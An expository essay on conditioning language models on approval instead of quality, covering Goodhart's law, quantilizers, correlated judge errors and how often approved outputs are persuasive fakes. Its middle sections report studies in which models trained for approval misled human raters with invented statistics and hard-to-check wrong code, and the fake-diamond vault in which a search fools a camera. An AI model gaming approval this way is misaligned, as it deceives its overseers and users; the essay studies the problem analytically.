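# Conditioning a generative model on approval instead of quality

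## What it means to condition on approval

A generative language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by drawing from them. It learned those probabilities from a very large body of mostly ordinary writing, and by default it produces text of roughly the same range. Users usually want something better. A common way to get it is to condition on approval, which means asking for the kind of text that expert readers praised, or generating many texts and keeping the ones that readers praise. But praise doesn't always match merit, a problem economists have discussed since the 1970s in connection with targets and statistics.

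Suppose someone asks a model for a proof of a theorem and adds that experts rated the proof excellent. A correct proof fits that description, but so does a proof with an error the experts missed, perhaps in a lemma that most readers skim. The request doesn't distinguish between the two because it specifies only the rating.

Approval is an observed favourable verdict on a text. The verdict may come from a panel of human raters, a reward model (a model that has learned from human ratings to predict the rating of a new text), or some other judge. Quality is what the verdict should track, such as whether a proof is correct or advice is sound. A persuasive fake is a text that wins approval without having the quality. It need not be written with bad intent, since a careful mathematician who overlooked a gap in a proof may have written one.

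The base distribution is the range of texts the model produces, with their probabilities, before anyone imposes a condition. Conditioning restricts that range to the cases where a stated event holds and rescales the probabilities so that they again add up to one. For approval, Bayes' rule gives

P(text | approved) = P(text) × P(approved | text) / P(approved).

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression for a model conditioned on positive feedback, multiplying the base probability of each response by the chance that the response would receive that feedback. So if raters are equally likely to approve two texts, conditioning doesn't change the odds between them. For example, if a sound proof is four times as likely as a particular fake under the base distribution, and raters cannot tell them apart, the sound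 proof is still four times as likely after conditioning.

Conditioning on approval is the same as conditioning on quality when the judge approves every correct answer and no incorrect one. Judges can come close to this when checking sums with known answers, but not when assessing legal advice or a long proof that they have read only once, while tired.

### What a camera can show

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls a condition of this kind an observation conditional, meaning a condition on what someone observes rather than on what is true. Its example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which a camera films a diamond in a vault and a model predicts what the camera will show. We can condition the model on footage that shows the diamond in place, but the footage would look the same if a thief had taken the diamond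 and put a screen with a picture of it in front of the lens. We would like to condition on the diamond being in the vault, but the model gives us no way to do that because it predicts footage.

Conditioning on an observation still gives the model some information about the world beyond the footage. Hubinger and colleagues picture the model as having hidden states that represent parts of the world. Given an observation, it infers which states most likely produced it. For example, if someone digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably in the ground yesterday. Similarly, a picture of a diamond is decent evidence of a diamond, and excellent evidence in a world with few thieves. How much conditioning on an observation reveals about a fact depends on how often one occurs without the other.

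For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world become text on the internet and then entries in a training corpus. A sentence reporting that experts rated a proof excellent is part of this camera's footage. The experts may have misjudged the proof, or the sentence may misreport their rating. Extra detail, such as the web address and date of the page where the praise appeared, makes an invented rating less likely. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that such metadata is also just an observation, which somebody could fake or mislabel.

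In the original vault scenario, by Christiano and colleagues, an AI system operates the vault's machinery and searches many possible sequences of actions for one whose predicted footage will look good to a human. If swapping in a fake diamond is among those sequences, the search may well find it. In the later version, Hubinger and colleagues mostly set the search aside and ask what one can do with the predictor alone. The thief with the screen then appears with roughly the probability the model assigns to such thieves, given the footage. In both versions, the footage can misrepresent what the vault contains, but the original adds a search that can exploit this.

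### Four ways to impose the condition

The simplest way to condition on approval is to assert the rating in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", meaning the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. The model wrote that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, after the Alignment Research Center, a research group in the field, it produced a text that claimed a full solution and outlined one. They concluded that they had obtained a text that claims to solve the problem, and could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt. No rater has read the output at this point, so the approval is only the model's estimate of what sort of text goes with such a claim, which includes boastful text. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives a similar example,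 in which a prompt asks for the plan of a good person, but a plan by someone who only thinks he is good would also fit. Some models hardly respond to the assertion. Luo and colleagues told an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, what critique its answer should expect to receive, and then gave it 500 mathematics problems. It solved 76.2% when the promised critique was glowing and 77.4% when it was damning.

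Ratings affect a model's output more if the model was trained with them. This involves labelling texts with their ratings, training the model on the labelled texts, and supplying the best label when asking for new ones. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, depending on whether its reward score reaches a threshold. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) writes the score itself into the prompt. Luo and colleagues used short written critiques from another model, GPT-5-nano. Their trained model solved 68.5% of the same 500 problems under a glowing critique and 17.1% under a damning one, so the critiques now had a large effect. But the base model had scored 63.8% before this training, so the trained model did only 4.7 percentage points better under a glowing critique and 46.7 points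 worse under a damning one.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, treats training on written feedback as a separate branch of research, at the opposite end from methods that reduce each judgement to a single number. The largest trial so far is by Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), a group based mainly at Nvidia, in *Introspective X Training*. They had a judge model score documents for writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and accuracy, and efficiency, and put the overall mark, from "low" to "high", in front of the text. They trained a model of 7.5 billion parameters from scratch, with labels on the mathematical and coding part of its data. It averaged 48.7 over eight benchmarks, against 43.1 for the same training without labels. These benchmarks have right answers, so the gain was in quality as well as approval, although only one of the judge's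 five criteria concerns correctness. When they replaced the labels with written critiques, the model scored 47.5 on one of two programming tests, below the 49.6 from ordinary training. They attribute this to the critiques' criteria, which were meant for prose in general and do not cover whether code is correct.

During training, a judge or a reward model reads each labelled text and gives it a mark. When the model writes something new, the user supplies the mark in advance. Luo and colleagues describe this difference in statistical terms, with feedback as a dependent variable in training and an independent variable in use. Nobody has awarded the new text its "high" mark, and the basis for that label is what the model has learned about this particular judge's past preferences.

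Selection generates the text first and judges it afterwards. Rejection sampling draws texts from the base distribution, judges each one, and discards failures until one passes. The accepted texts follow the formula above exactly, even if the model has learned nothing about ratings. Best-of-n draws n texts, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score, so the bar depends on how good the other draws are. Both methods provide approval of the specific text, which neither prompts nor labels can offer. When there are many texts to judge, however, the approval seldom comes from a person. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took n as high as 60,000 and used a reward model to do the scoring. A reward model can introduce new fakes, because it may give a high score to a text that would not have fooled any of the people whose ratings it learned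 from.

Finally, one can fine-tune the model on the samples that passed, which means training it further on only those texts, so that it produces similar ones without any selection. Luo and colleagues tested this as one of their comparisons, using only samples with correct answers, and average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 30.4%. The judge sees only the training samples, so later outputs go unchecked, and the model learns to imitate any fake that passed. Each repetition also shifts the base distribution, so the next round starts from where the last one ended. Luo and colleagues saw a version of this with their critique-trained model, which they improved in rounds by asking it for answers that would earn praise, collecting new critiques and training again. When the requested praise included concision, the answers got shorter and shorter and training became unstable,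 until they removed such praise from the conditions.

Hubinger and colleagues count all of these as conditioning, along with some forms of reinforcement learning, which produce the same distribution under suitable assumptions.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind persuasive fakes is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975, when writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. Gao and colleagues quote the familiar version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

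*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. It starts with a "regulator" who cares about a goal but can see only a measure of it, and who admits only states of the world where the measure reaches a threshold. Conditioning on approval is the same kind of selection, with texts as the states and ratings as the measure.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. A rating reflects quality plus some luck, and selecting for high ratings selects for both. Among the proofs with the best marks, a larger share than usual had a lenient reader. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also mild in their simple model, where the noise is independent and normally distributed. Texts above the rating cutoff are still better on average than texts below it, but not as good as their ratings suggest.

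In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may well be better, and a reward model trained only on ordinary answers can learn that longer is always better. The top-scoring answer then goes on for pages after it has made its point.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts to raise a measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, well-informed people tend to write more, so length correlates with quality, but padding a thin answer makes it longer without adding information.

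Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, an author who knows that the raters check the references but skip the algebra will take more care over the references than the algebra.

The four kinds of Goodhart's law have different requirements. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, selection alone is enough for the regressional and extremal kinds, while the causal kind requires an intervention by the regulator and the adversarial kind requires another agent. Someone who only picks among finished texts therefore avoids causal Goodhart but can still face the adversarial kind. A base distribution learned from human writing includes sales copy, padded grant applications and essays written with an examiner in mind, so some of the adversaries acted before the model existed. A model that has to infer who wrote an impressive text may also infer a deceptive author.

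### Distance from the base, and explicit optimization

The usual measure for comparing how far conditioning and stronger methods move the model is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. It is the average, over texts drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between each text's probability under the new distribution and its probability under the base distribution. It is zero if nothing has changed. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats and base-two logarithms give it in bits, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits.

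If raters approve one text in a thousand, and always give the same text the same verdict, then conditioning on approval makes each approved text exactly a thousand times more likely. The divergence from the original model is therefore the logarithm of a thousand, about 6.9 nats or 10 bits. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. This is lower because the best of a thousand draws falls short of the top thousandth more than a third of the time. Even with the 60,000 draws they used, the divergence is only about 10 nats.

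Explicit optimization means training a model, or running a search, to make an approval score as high as possible. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) set out what became the standard method for text. People compare samples, a reward model is trained on their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to increase its reward. Many systems subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the base distribution, which is called KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Without a penalty or an early stop, nothing in the procedure keeps the model's output close to what it produced before. KL divergence is a rough measure of optimization pressure, but Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed a far larger divergence than best-of-n for the same effect.

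The quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lies between ordinary sampling and maximization. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, a quantilizer ranks the options in a base distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, where a maximizer would take the single best. Picking from the top tenth makes no option more than ten times as likely as before, so the expected harm is guaranteed to be at most ten times that of the base distribution. A model conditioned on a high rating is already close to being a quantilizer, as *Quantilizers and Generative Models* observes. But the guarantee weakens as q shrinks. RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, noted that for a prompted language model q is the probability that a human would have written that prompt, which is usually tiny. If a prompt would open one text in a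 million, the bound allows a millionfold increase in expected harm and so offers little protection.

Conditioning on approval may be safer than optimizing for it because an approved sample is something the model might have written anyway, and no process has searched for what the raters overlook. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the danger extremal Goodhart, which sets in when hard optimization pushes outputs outside the typical range. But a strict enough condition also leaves the typical range, and if bad text that looks good is common in the base distribution, it can be approved without any optimization. It is therefore unclear whether conditioning on approval fails less badly or just reaches the same failure another way.

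## Estimating how many approved texts are fakes

For a yes-or-no verdict, the share of fakes among approved texts depends on how common fakes and real successes are in the base distribution, and on how often the rater approves each. We can write Bayes' rule once for fakes and once for real successes, then divide the first by the second. P(approved) cancels, which leaves

P(fake | approved) / P(real | approved) = [P(fake) / P(real)] × [P(approved | fake) / P(approved | real)].

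The first factor on the right describes the model and the task, and the second describes the rater.

Suppose a user wants a solution to a hard mathematical problem. One output in 1,000,000 is a real solution, and one in 10,000 is a convincing fake, meaning a wrong solution that a rater might approve. The rater approves 90% of the real solutions, 5% of the convincing fakes, and nothing else. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

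In 100 million outputs we expect about 100 real solutions and 10,000 convincing fakes, so the odds start at 100 to 1 in favour of a fake. The rater approves 90 of the real solutions and 500 of the fakes. The odds are now 500 to 90, or about 5.6 to 1, so about 85% of the 590 approved texts are fakes. The formula gives the same odds, since 100 × (0.05 / 0.9) is about 5.6.

This rater is quite good, since it is 18 times as likely to approve a real solution as a convincing fake. Approval raises a text's chance of being a real solution from one in a million to about 15%. Most approved texts are still fakes, because fakes were a hundred times as common as real solutions to begin with.

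A model that is only told in its prompt that experts approved the proof would produce the same mixture of real solutions and fakes if it had accurately learned the base rates and the rater's habits.

### Adding raters

The user could ask a second rater to judge the 590 approved texts. Suppose this rater has the same pass rates and that, among real texts and among fakes, its verdicts are independent of the first rater's. The second rater approves 81 of the 90 real solutions and 25 of the 500 fakes, so fakes are now 25 of the 106 texts that both raters approved, or about 24%. Each further rater of this kind divides the odds that an approved text is fake by 18, so a third would bring the share of fakes below 2%.

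But a fake that fooled one expert may well fool another. Suppose that 2% of the 10,000 convincing fakes, or 200, fool every rater, perhaps because they rely on a false lemma that everyone in the field believes. To keep the single-rater rate at 5%, each rater must also approve 300 of the other 9,800, or about 3.06%. The first rater still approves 500 fakes and 90 real solutions. The second rater approves all 200 of the fakes that fool everyone, plus about 9 of the other 300. That leaves 209 fakes and 81 real solutions, so about 72% of the texts that both raters approved are fakes.

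Adding a third rater slightly increases the share of approved texts that are fakes. Hardly any ordinary fakes are left to remove, but the rater still rejects a tenth of the real solutions.

| Raters who must all approve | Real solutions kept | Fakes among approved texts, independent raters | Fakes among approved texts, 2% fool everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 81% | 24% | 72% |
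| 3 | 73% | 1.7% | 73% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.005% | 77% |
| 10 | 35% | under 0.001% | 85% |

Relaxing the rule to eight approvals out of ten keeps 93% of the real solutions, but about 68% of the approved texts are still fakes. Even if the raters never rejected a real solution, they would approve 200 universal fakes for every 100 real solutions, so at least two thirds of the approved texts would be fakes. More raters can catch errors that one rater happened to miss, but not errors that all of them miss. Adding raters of this kind could reduce the share of fakes to 10% only if there were about 11 universal fakes in 10,000 texts instead of 200.

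A blind spot of this size seems realistic. In the example, the two raters' verdicts on fakes have a correlation of 0.39. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.02% expected under independence.

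Under a standard formula from survey statistics, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. For Kohli's panel, that number is 2.2. It approaches 1/r as n grows, so even unlimited similar models would carry only about as much information as 2.6 independent judges. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%.

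Human raters also share errors, though apparently fewer. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. The comparison may favor humans somewhat, because a majority of the same group of annotators determined the correct answers.

Better judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Each model chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Their average error correlation was 0.56, so the three models are worth about 1.4 independent judges. Across six frontier models, errors correlated about as strongly between models from different companies as between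 models from the same company.

Weaker models did make different mistakes. The correlation between a frontier model's errors and a small open-weight model's errors averaged 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to the six frontier ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the small models also made many more errors, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

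Hossain and colleagues also distinguish errors that most judges share from errors that a smaller group shares. If only some judges have a weakness, one can favor texts that the other judges support. This doesn't work for the universal fakes in the example, because every rater approves them, so no way of counting votes can separate them from real solutions.

### A bound that ignores how convincing the fakes are

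The calculation so far requires an estimate of how often fakes fool the raters. A cruder result does without one. Approved fakes are a subset of all fakes, so the probability that a text is both fake and approved cannot exceed the probability that it is fake. Dividing by P(approved) gives

P(fake | approved) ≤ P(fake) / P(approved).

This holds even if every fake fools every rater, so shared blind spots cannot break it.

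The bound is a special case of Taylor's 2015 guarantee that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The guarantee holds because quantilizing makes no single option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that this limit holds even for an option that straddles the cutoff, which gets the probability left over from the options above it.

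Conditioning on approval obeys the same limit with q equal to P(approved), because P(approved | text) is at most one. If we assign a penalty of one to each fake and zero to every other text, the expected penalty is the probability of a fake, and the limit becomes the bound above. According to MIRI, no strategy that keeps the expected penalty within this limit can score higher than quantilization.

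The bound is useful when approval is common and fakes are rare. Suppose a model writes summaries of news articles, raters approve 40% of them, and one summary in 1,000 is a convincing fake. Then at most 0.25% of approved summaries are fakes, even if the raters approve every fake. If the raters approve only 1% of summaries, the bound rises to 10%. If they approve one in 1,000, it reaches 100% and gives no information.

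In the mathematical example, the rater approves 590 outputs in 100 million, and one output in 10,000 is a convincing fake. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a bound of about 17, which is useless because no probability can exceed one. Multiplying the bound by the fraction of fakes that the rater approves, 5%, gives the exact answer of 85%.

The bound would stay high here even with a better rater. Every approved text is either a real solution or a fake, so P(approved) is at most P(real) + P(fake). The bound is therefore at least P(fake) / (P(real) + P(fake)), which is the share of fakes among plausible candidates before anyone judges them. In the example, that share is 99%. Where fakes outnumber real successes, any reassurance that approved texts are real has to come from evidence about the raters.

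Taylor's caveat about repeated games matters for text. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in such games, and writing a proof lemma by lemma is rather like playing one. If a user picks each lemma from the top tenth of candidates, a particular pair of lemmas can become 100 times as likely as before, and a particular sequence of ten can become ten billion times as likely. An error in how the lemmas fit together can therefore become far more common than a reader would expect from the 10% approval rate at each step. For text written this way, the q in the bound has to cover the whole chain of selections.

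The other caveat applies when ordinary options tend to be either very good or very bad. If we know only that the base distribution is acceptable on average, a few excellent texts may be making up for many harmful ones. If the raters reject the excellent texts, perhaps because they are unorthodox, selection keeps the harm and loses the benefit. Carey shows that a quantilizer has no performance guarantee if the unmeasured part of quality can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. The bound on fakes avoids this problem because it depends on how common fakes are, not on average quality.

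### Where the numbers could come from

The approval rate is easy to measure by counting. To estimate how often raters approve real successes and how often they approve fakes, one can slip solutions known to be correct and solutions known to be wrong in among the texts they judge.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to produce such fakes in bulk. A model receives a question and instructions to give an incorrect answer and defend it with confident but flawed reasoning, without hinting that anything is wrong. An evaluator then has to recognise that both the answer and the reasoning are bad. In another version, the answer is correct and only the reasoning is misleading, which is closer to a proof that reaches a true theorem through a false step.

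Deliberate fakes may not resemble the ones a model produces by accident. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It was almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on wrong outputs from models that had become misleading without anyone intending it. Human raters might show a similar gap, in which case a test with planted fakes would overstate their reliability.

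The labels in such tests can also be wrong. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) checked a model judge that flags factual errors in answers based on source documents. People reviewed 25 flags that looked like false alarms because the answers had avoided the false claim the test tried to induce. None turned out to be a false alarm. In 22 cases the judge had found some other error, in two the test's label was wrong, and one was unclear. Without this review, the judge would have seemed to reject far more good answers than it did.

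When a check of n cases finds no errors, the "rule of three" puts the true error rate below 3/n with about 95% confidence. For the 25 flags, this gives an upper limit of 12%. *Eval-Pair Matrix* reports a limit of about 10% for errors that the judge had missed. These limits are too loose for hard tasks. In the worked example, it matters whether universal fakes are 2% or 0.1% of the total, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 fakes and a rater who never misses the same kind. Showing that convincing fakes are rarer than one output in 10,000 would take about 30,000 thoroughly checked outputs with no convincing fakes among them.

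The base rate of real solutions is even harder to estimate. If the rate is one in a million, a user would need to examine millions of outputs to find a few real solutions. Auditing a sample of the approved texts may be more practical, since it measures the share of fakes directly.

Rough inputs can still be informative. If any one input is off by a factor of two, the odds that an approved text is fake double or halve. With one rater, the estimate of 85% would become 92% or 74%, so most approved texts would still be fakes. With two independent raters, the estimate of 24% would become 38% or 13%, which could well change what the user does.

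### What raters wrongly reward

The 5% pass rate for fakes in the example is probably too low. Wen and colleagues measured the equivalent rate for paid human raters on two tasks. In the first, 35 people recruited on the freelancing site Upwork read a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with the model's argument for that answer. They were mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and had three minutes to choose between two answers. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts.

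Before any training for approval, the raters accepted 41.0% and 46.7% of the wrong answers in two versions of the reading task, and 29.6% of the wrong programs. If fakes passed at that last rate in the worked example, 97% of the approved texts would be fakes instead of 85%. The reading task was a harsh test, because a rater who guessed between the two answers would accept a wrong answer half the time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), which few people can read carefully in three minutes. But paid raters who work through many texts often have little time for each.

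Wen and colleagues then trained the models to score well with automatic stand-ins for human approval. Raters now accepted 65.1% and 70.2% of the wrong answers, and 47.9% of the wrong programs, although the models had barely become more accurate. The raters' comments suggest this was partly because the trained models supported wrong answers with invented evidence that looked more relevant. They also argued more consistently for one answer, while the earlier models sometimes began by defending one and ended with the other. One rater accepted a wrong answer because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics.

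The wrong programs had become harder to read, so raters relied on tests instead of following the logic. They typically wrote only a few simple tests, and the programs often passed them all. In one example, a program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The model's earlier program for the same problem was better, passing 58.3% of the full set, but it was easier to reject because it often failed the rater's first test.

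*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) isolated the effect of tone by giving models hidden instructions to write with either authority or caution, and in either simple or complex language. Crowdworkers rated 1,500 of the texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more in assertive texts. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious texts contained more.

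Overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. These correlations don't show what causes what, since a rater who likes an answer may also perceive it as more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found signs of such a halo effect when they showed raters answers that belonged to a different question. The raters marked these answers down for factual errors as well as for relevance, although being paired with the wrong question doesn't make an answer less accurate. In a separate test with 900 texts, refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

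Length and references have a similar influence. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed a group of evaluators through three rounds of judging model answers. The evaluators tended to treat dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, which helped errors go unnoticed. Hosking and colleagues cite Kabir and colleagues' (2023) comparison of answers to programming questions, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. They attribute this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

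Such biases can also create shared blind spots even when no fake fools everyone. Suppose half the convincing fakes in the worked example are assertive and half are hesitant, and that every rater approves 8% of the assertive ones and 2% of the hesitant ones. The average approval rate for these fakes is still 5%. But 80% of the fakes that pass the first rater are assertive, so the second rater approves 6.8% of them instead of 5%. After two raters, about 30% of approved texts are fakes, compared with 24% if the raters had no shared preference. The effect is modest here, but it grows as the preference gets stronger.

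Replacing people with a model judge means estimating all these rates again, because the two may approve different texts. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), two people rated the trustworthiness of 180 claims that a model judge had either accepted or rejected. Accepted claims averaged 3.24 and rejected ones 2.95. A random accepted claim has about a 59% chance of a higher human rating than a random rejected one, where 50% would mean no relation. Some of the mismatch comes from differences between the two raters, whose average ratings were 3.53 and 2.75. The study compares the judge's approval only with human approval, so it cannot show whether the judge or the people came closer to the truth.

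### Why hard tasks favour fakes

As a task gets harder, real solutions become rarer but convincing fakes may not, so fakes can make up a larger share of approved texts. With the single rater from the worked example and convincing fakes held at one output in 10,000, about 0.06% of approved texts are fakes if one output in 100 is a real solution. The share rises to about 5% if real solutions are one in 10,000, 85% if they are one in a million, and 99.8% if they are one in 100 million.

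Programming offers a way to test this, because a program can be checked with a few tests and then with many more. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew at least 200 programs per problem from models of varying ability. They treated a program as approved if it passed the standard tests and as correct if it also passed a much larger hidden set. The rate of approved but incorrect programs was steadily higher for models with lower ordinary accuracy.

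Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some program passes, but it doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Several weaker models therefore could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. When problems vary in difficulty, more attempts can even do harm, because the problems that go longest without a passing program tend to be the hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized each incorrect program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

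*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that in mathematics, too, some solutions passed automatic marking but failed when people read them, and drawing more samples did not close the gap. On AIME, a difficult school competition, general-purpose models had a much higher rate of such solutions than models specialised in mathematics.

The effect can be large on research problems. In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent included a verifier that judged its solutions in ordinary language. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 212 solutions came back as potentially correct. Human mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of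 them, and 137 of those (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed.

Another 50 were technically correct but answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often because a literal reading of the problem made it trivial. Only 13 solutions, or 6.5%, correctly addressed the intended problem. Excluding the 12 solutions that nobody could grade, the verifier improved the odds of a good solution by a factor of at most 3.6. If it rejected no good solutions, the odds against a good one were 675 to 13 before its verdict and 187 to 13 afterwards. If it did reject some, the improvement was smaller. The rater in the worked example improves the odds by a factor of 18.

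A formal proof checker, which verifies every logical step by computer, would have caught the 137 flawed solutions. The other 50 might have passed, because a checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement it was given, and in these cases that statement didn't match the intended question. Feng and colleagues note that an expert still has to decide whether a formally verified proof addresses the intended question.

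## Deciding how high to set the bar

Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no, so the user has to decide how high a score to demand. A higher bar removes more bad texts, but the texts that clear it also tend to be ones the judge overrated. To study the balance between these effects, we can write the score as U = V + X, where V is the text's quality and X is the rating error, which is positive when the judge overrates the text. The user needs to know how the average V of the accepted texts changes as the bar on U rises.

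Suppose first that V and X are independent and normally distributed, and measure each from its own average. We can split quality into a part proportional to the score and a remainder, V = sU + W, and choose s so that W is uncorrelated with U. This makes s the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. Since X is independent of V, the covariance is just Var(V), and the variance of U is Var(V) + Var(X). So

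s = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

With normal distributions, W is then independent of U and averages zero at every score. Each extra point of score therefore brings s points of quality on average, and the rest is error. The value of s is one half if quality and error vary equally, and one fifth if the error has twice the standard deviation of quality.

This share is the same at every height, so raising the bar always improves average quality. With V and X both standard normal, average quality is about 1.9 in the top 1% of scores and 2.8 in the top 0.01%, and the average scores are twice these values. Under this regressional kind of Goodhart's law, the only reason to stop raising the bar is that a higher bar requires generating more texts.

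### Light and heavy tails

Under a normal distribution, very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about what happens under other distributions as the bar rises without limit. Both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average.

Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. It has two further conditions:

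- X is subexponential, which means that the chance of two independent errors adding up to more than x approaches twice the chance of a single error exceeding x. Roughly, when two errors have a huge total, one of them accounts for nearly all of it.
- Extreme quality is sufficiently rarer than extreme error. For some p greater than 1, the ratio t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) shrinks to zero as t grows.

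Under these conditions, the average quality of texts scoring at least t returns to the average of the base distribution as t rises. A user with an extremely high bar does no better than someone who takes the first text the model writes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x², and the bar is 100. A text of quality 0 needs an error above 100 to pass, a 1 in 10,000 chance. A text of quality 3 needs an error above 97, a chance of about 1 in 9,400, so it is only 6% more likely to pass. With the bar at 1,000, its advantage is 0.6%. Quality then barely affects which texts pass, so the accepted texts have nearly the same mix of quality as the base distribution. The full proof also has to cover texts of very high quality, which are too rare to change the average, and texts that pass by combining high quality with a large error, which are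 rare because one enormous error is more likely than fairly high quality and a fairly large error together.

Theorem 6 applies when the error has a light enough tail that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, shrinks to zero as t grows. Normal error meets this condition. If quality also has no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted texts grows without limit as the bar rises. For example, with standard normal error and a bar of 10, a text of quality 3 is more than 100 billion times as likely to pass as a text of quality 0. High quality is rare, but once the bar is high enough, it is a more likely way to reach the bar than error alone.

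In practice, quality often has an upper limit, since a proof cannot be more than correct. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-n in that case when error is independent of quality. Its two theorems show that, as n grows, average quality approaches the maximum if the error is normal but returns to the base model's average if the error is heavy-tailed. The paper also covers error with exponential tails, as in the Laplace distribution, for which average quality levels off between those two values.

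### One large error in 10,000

These results describe limits, but a user has to choose a bar well short of the limit. Suppose V and the ordinary rating error are both standard normal, but one text in 10,000, regardless of its quality, gets an extra 10 points by mistake. In a million texts, about 100 have inflated scores.

| Scores accepted | Texts accepted per million | Inflated texts among them | Average quality | Average quality if no scores were inflated |
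|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 1.87 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 2.16 | 2.38 |
| Top 0.02% | 200 | 100 | 1.40 | 2.68 |
| Top 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 0.05 | 2.80 |
| Top 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 1.24 | 3.17 |

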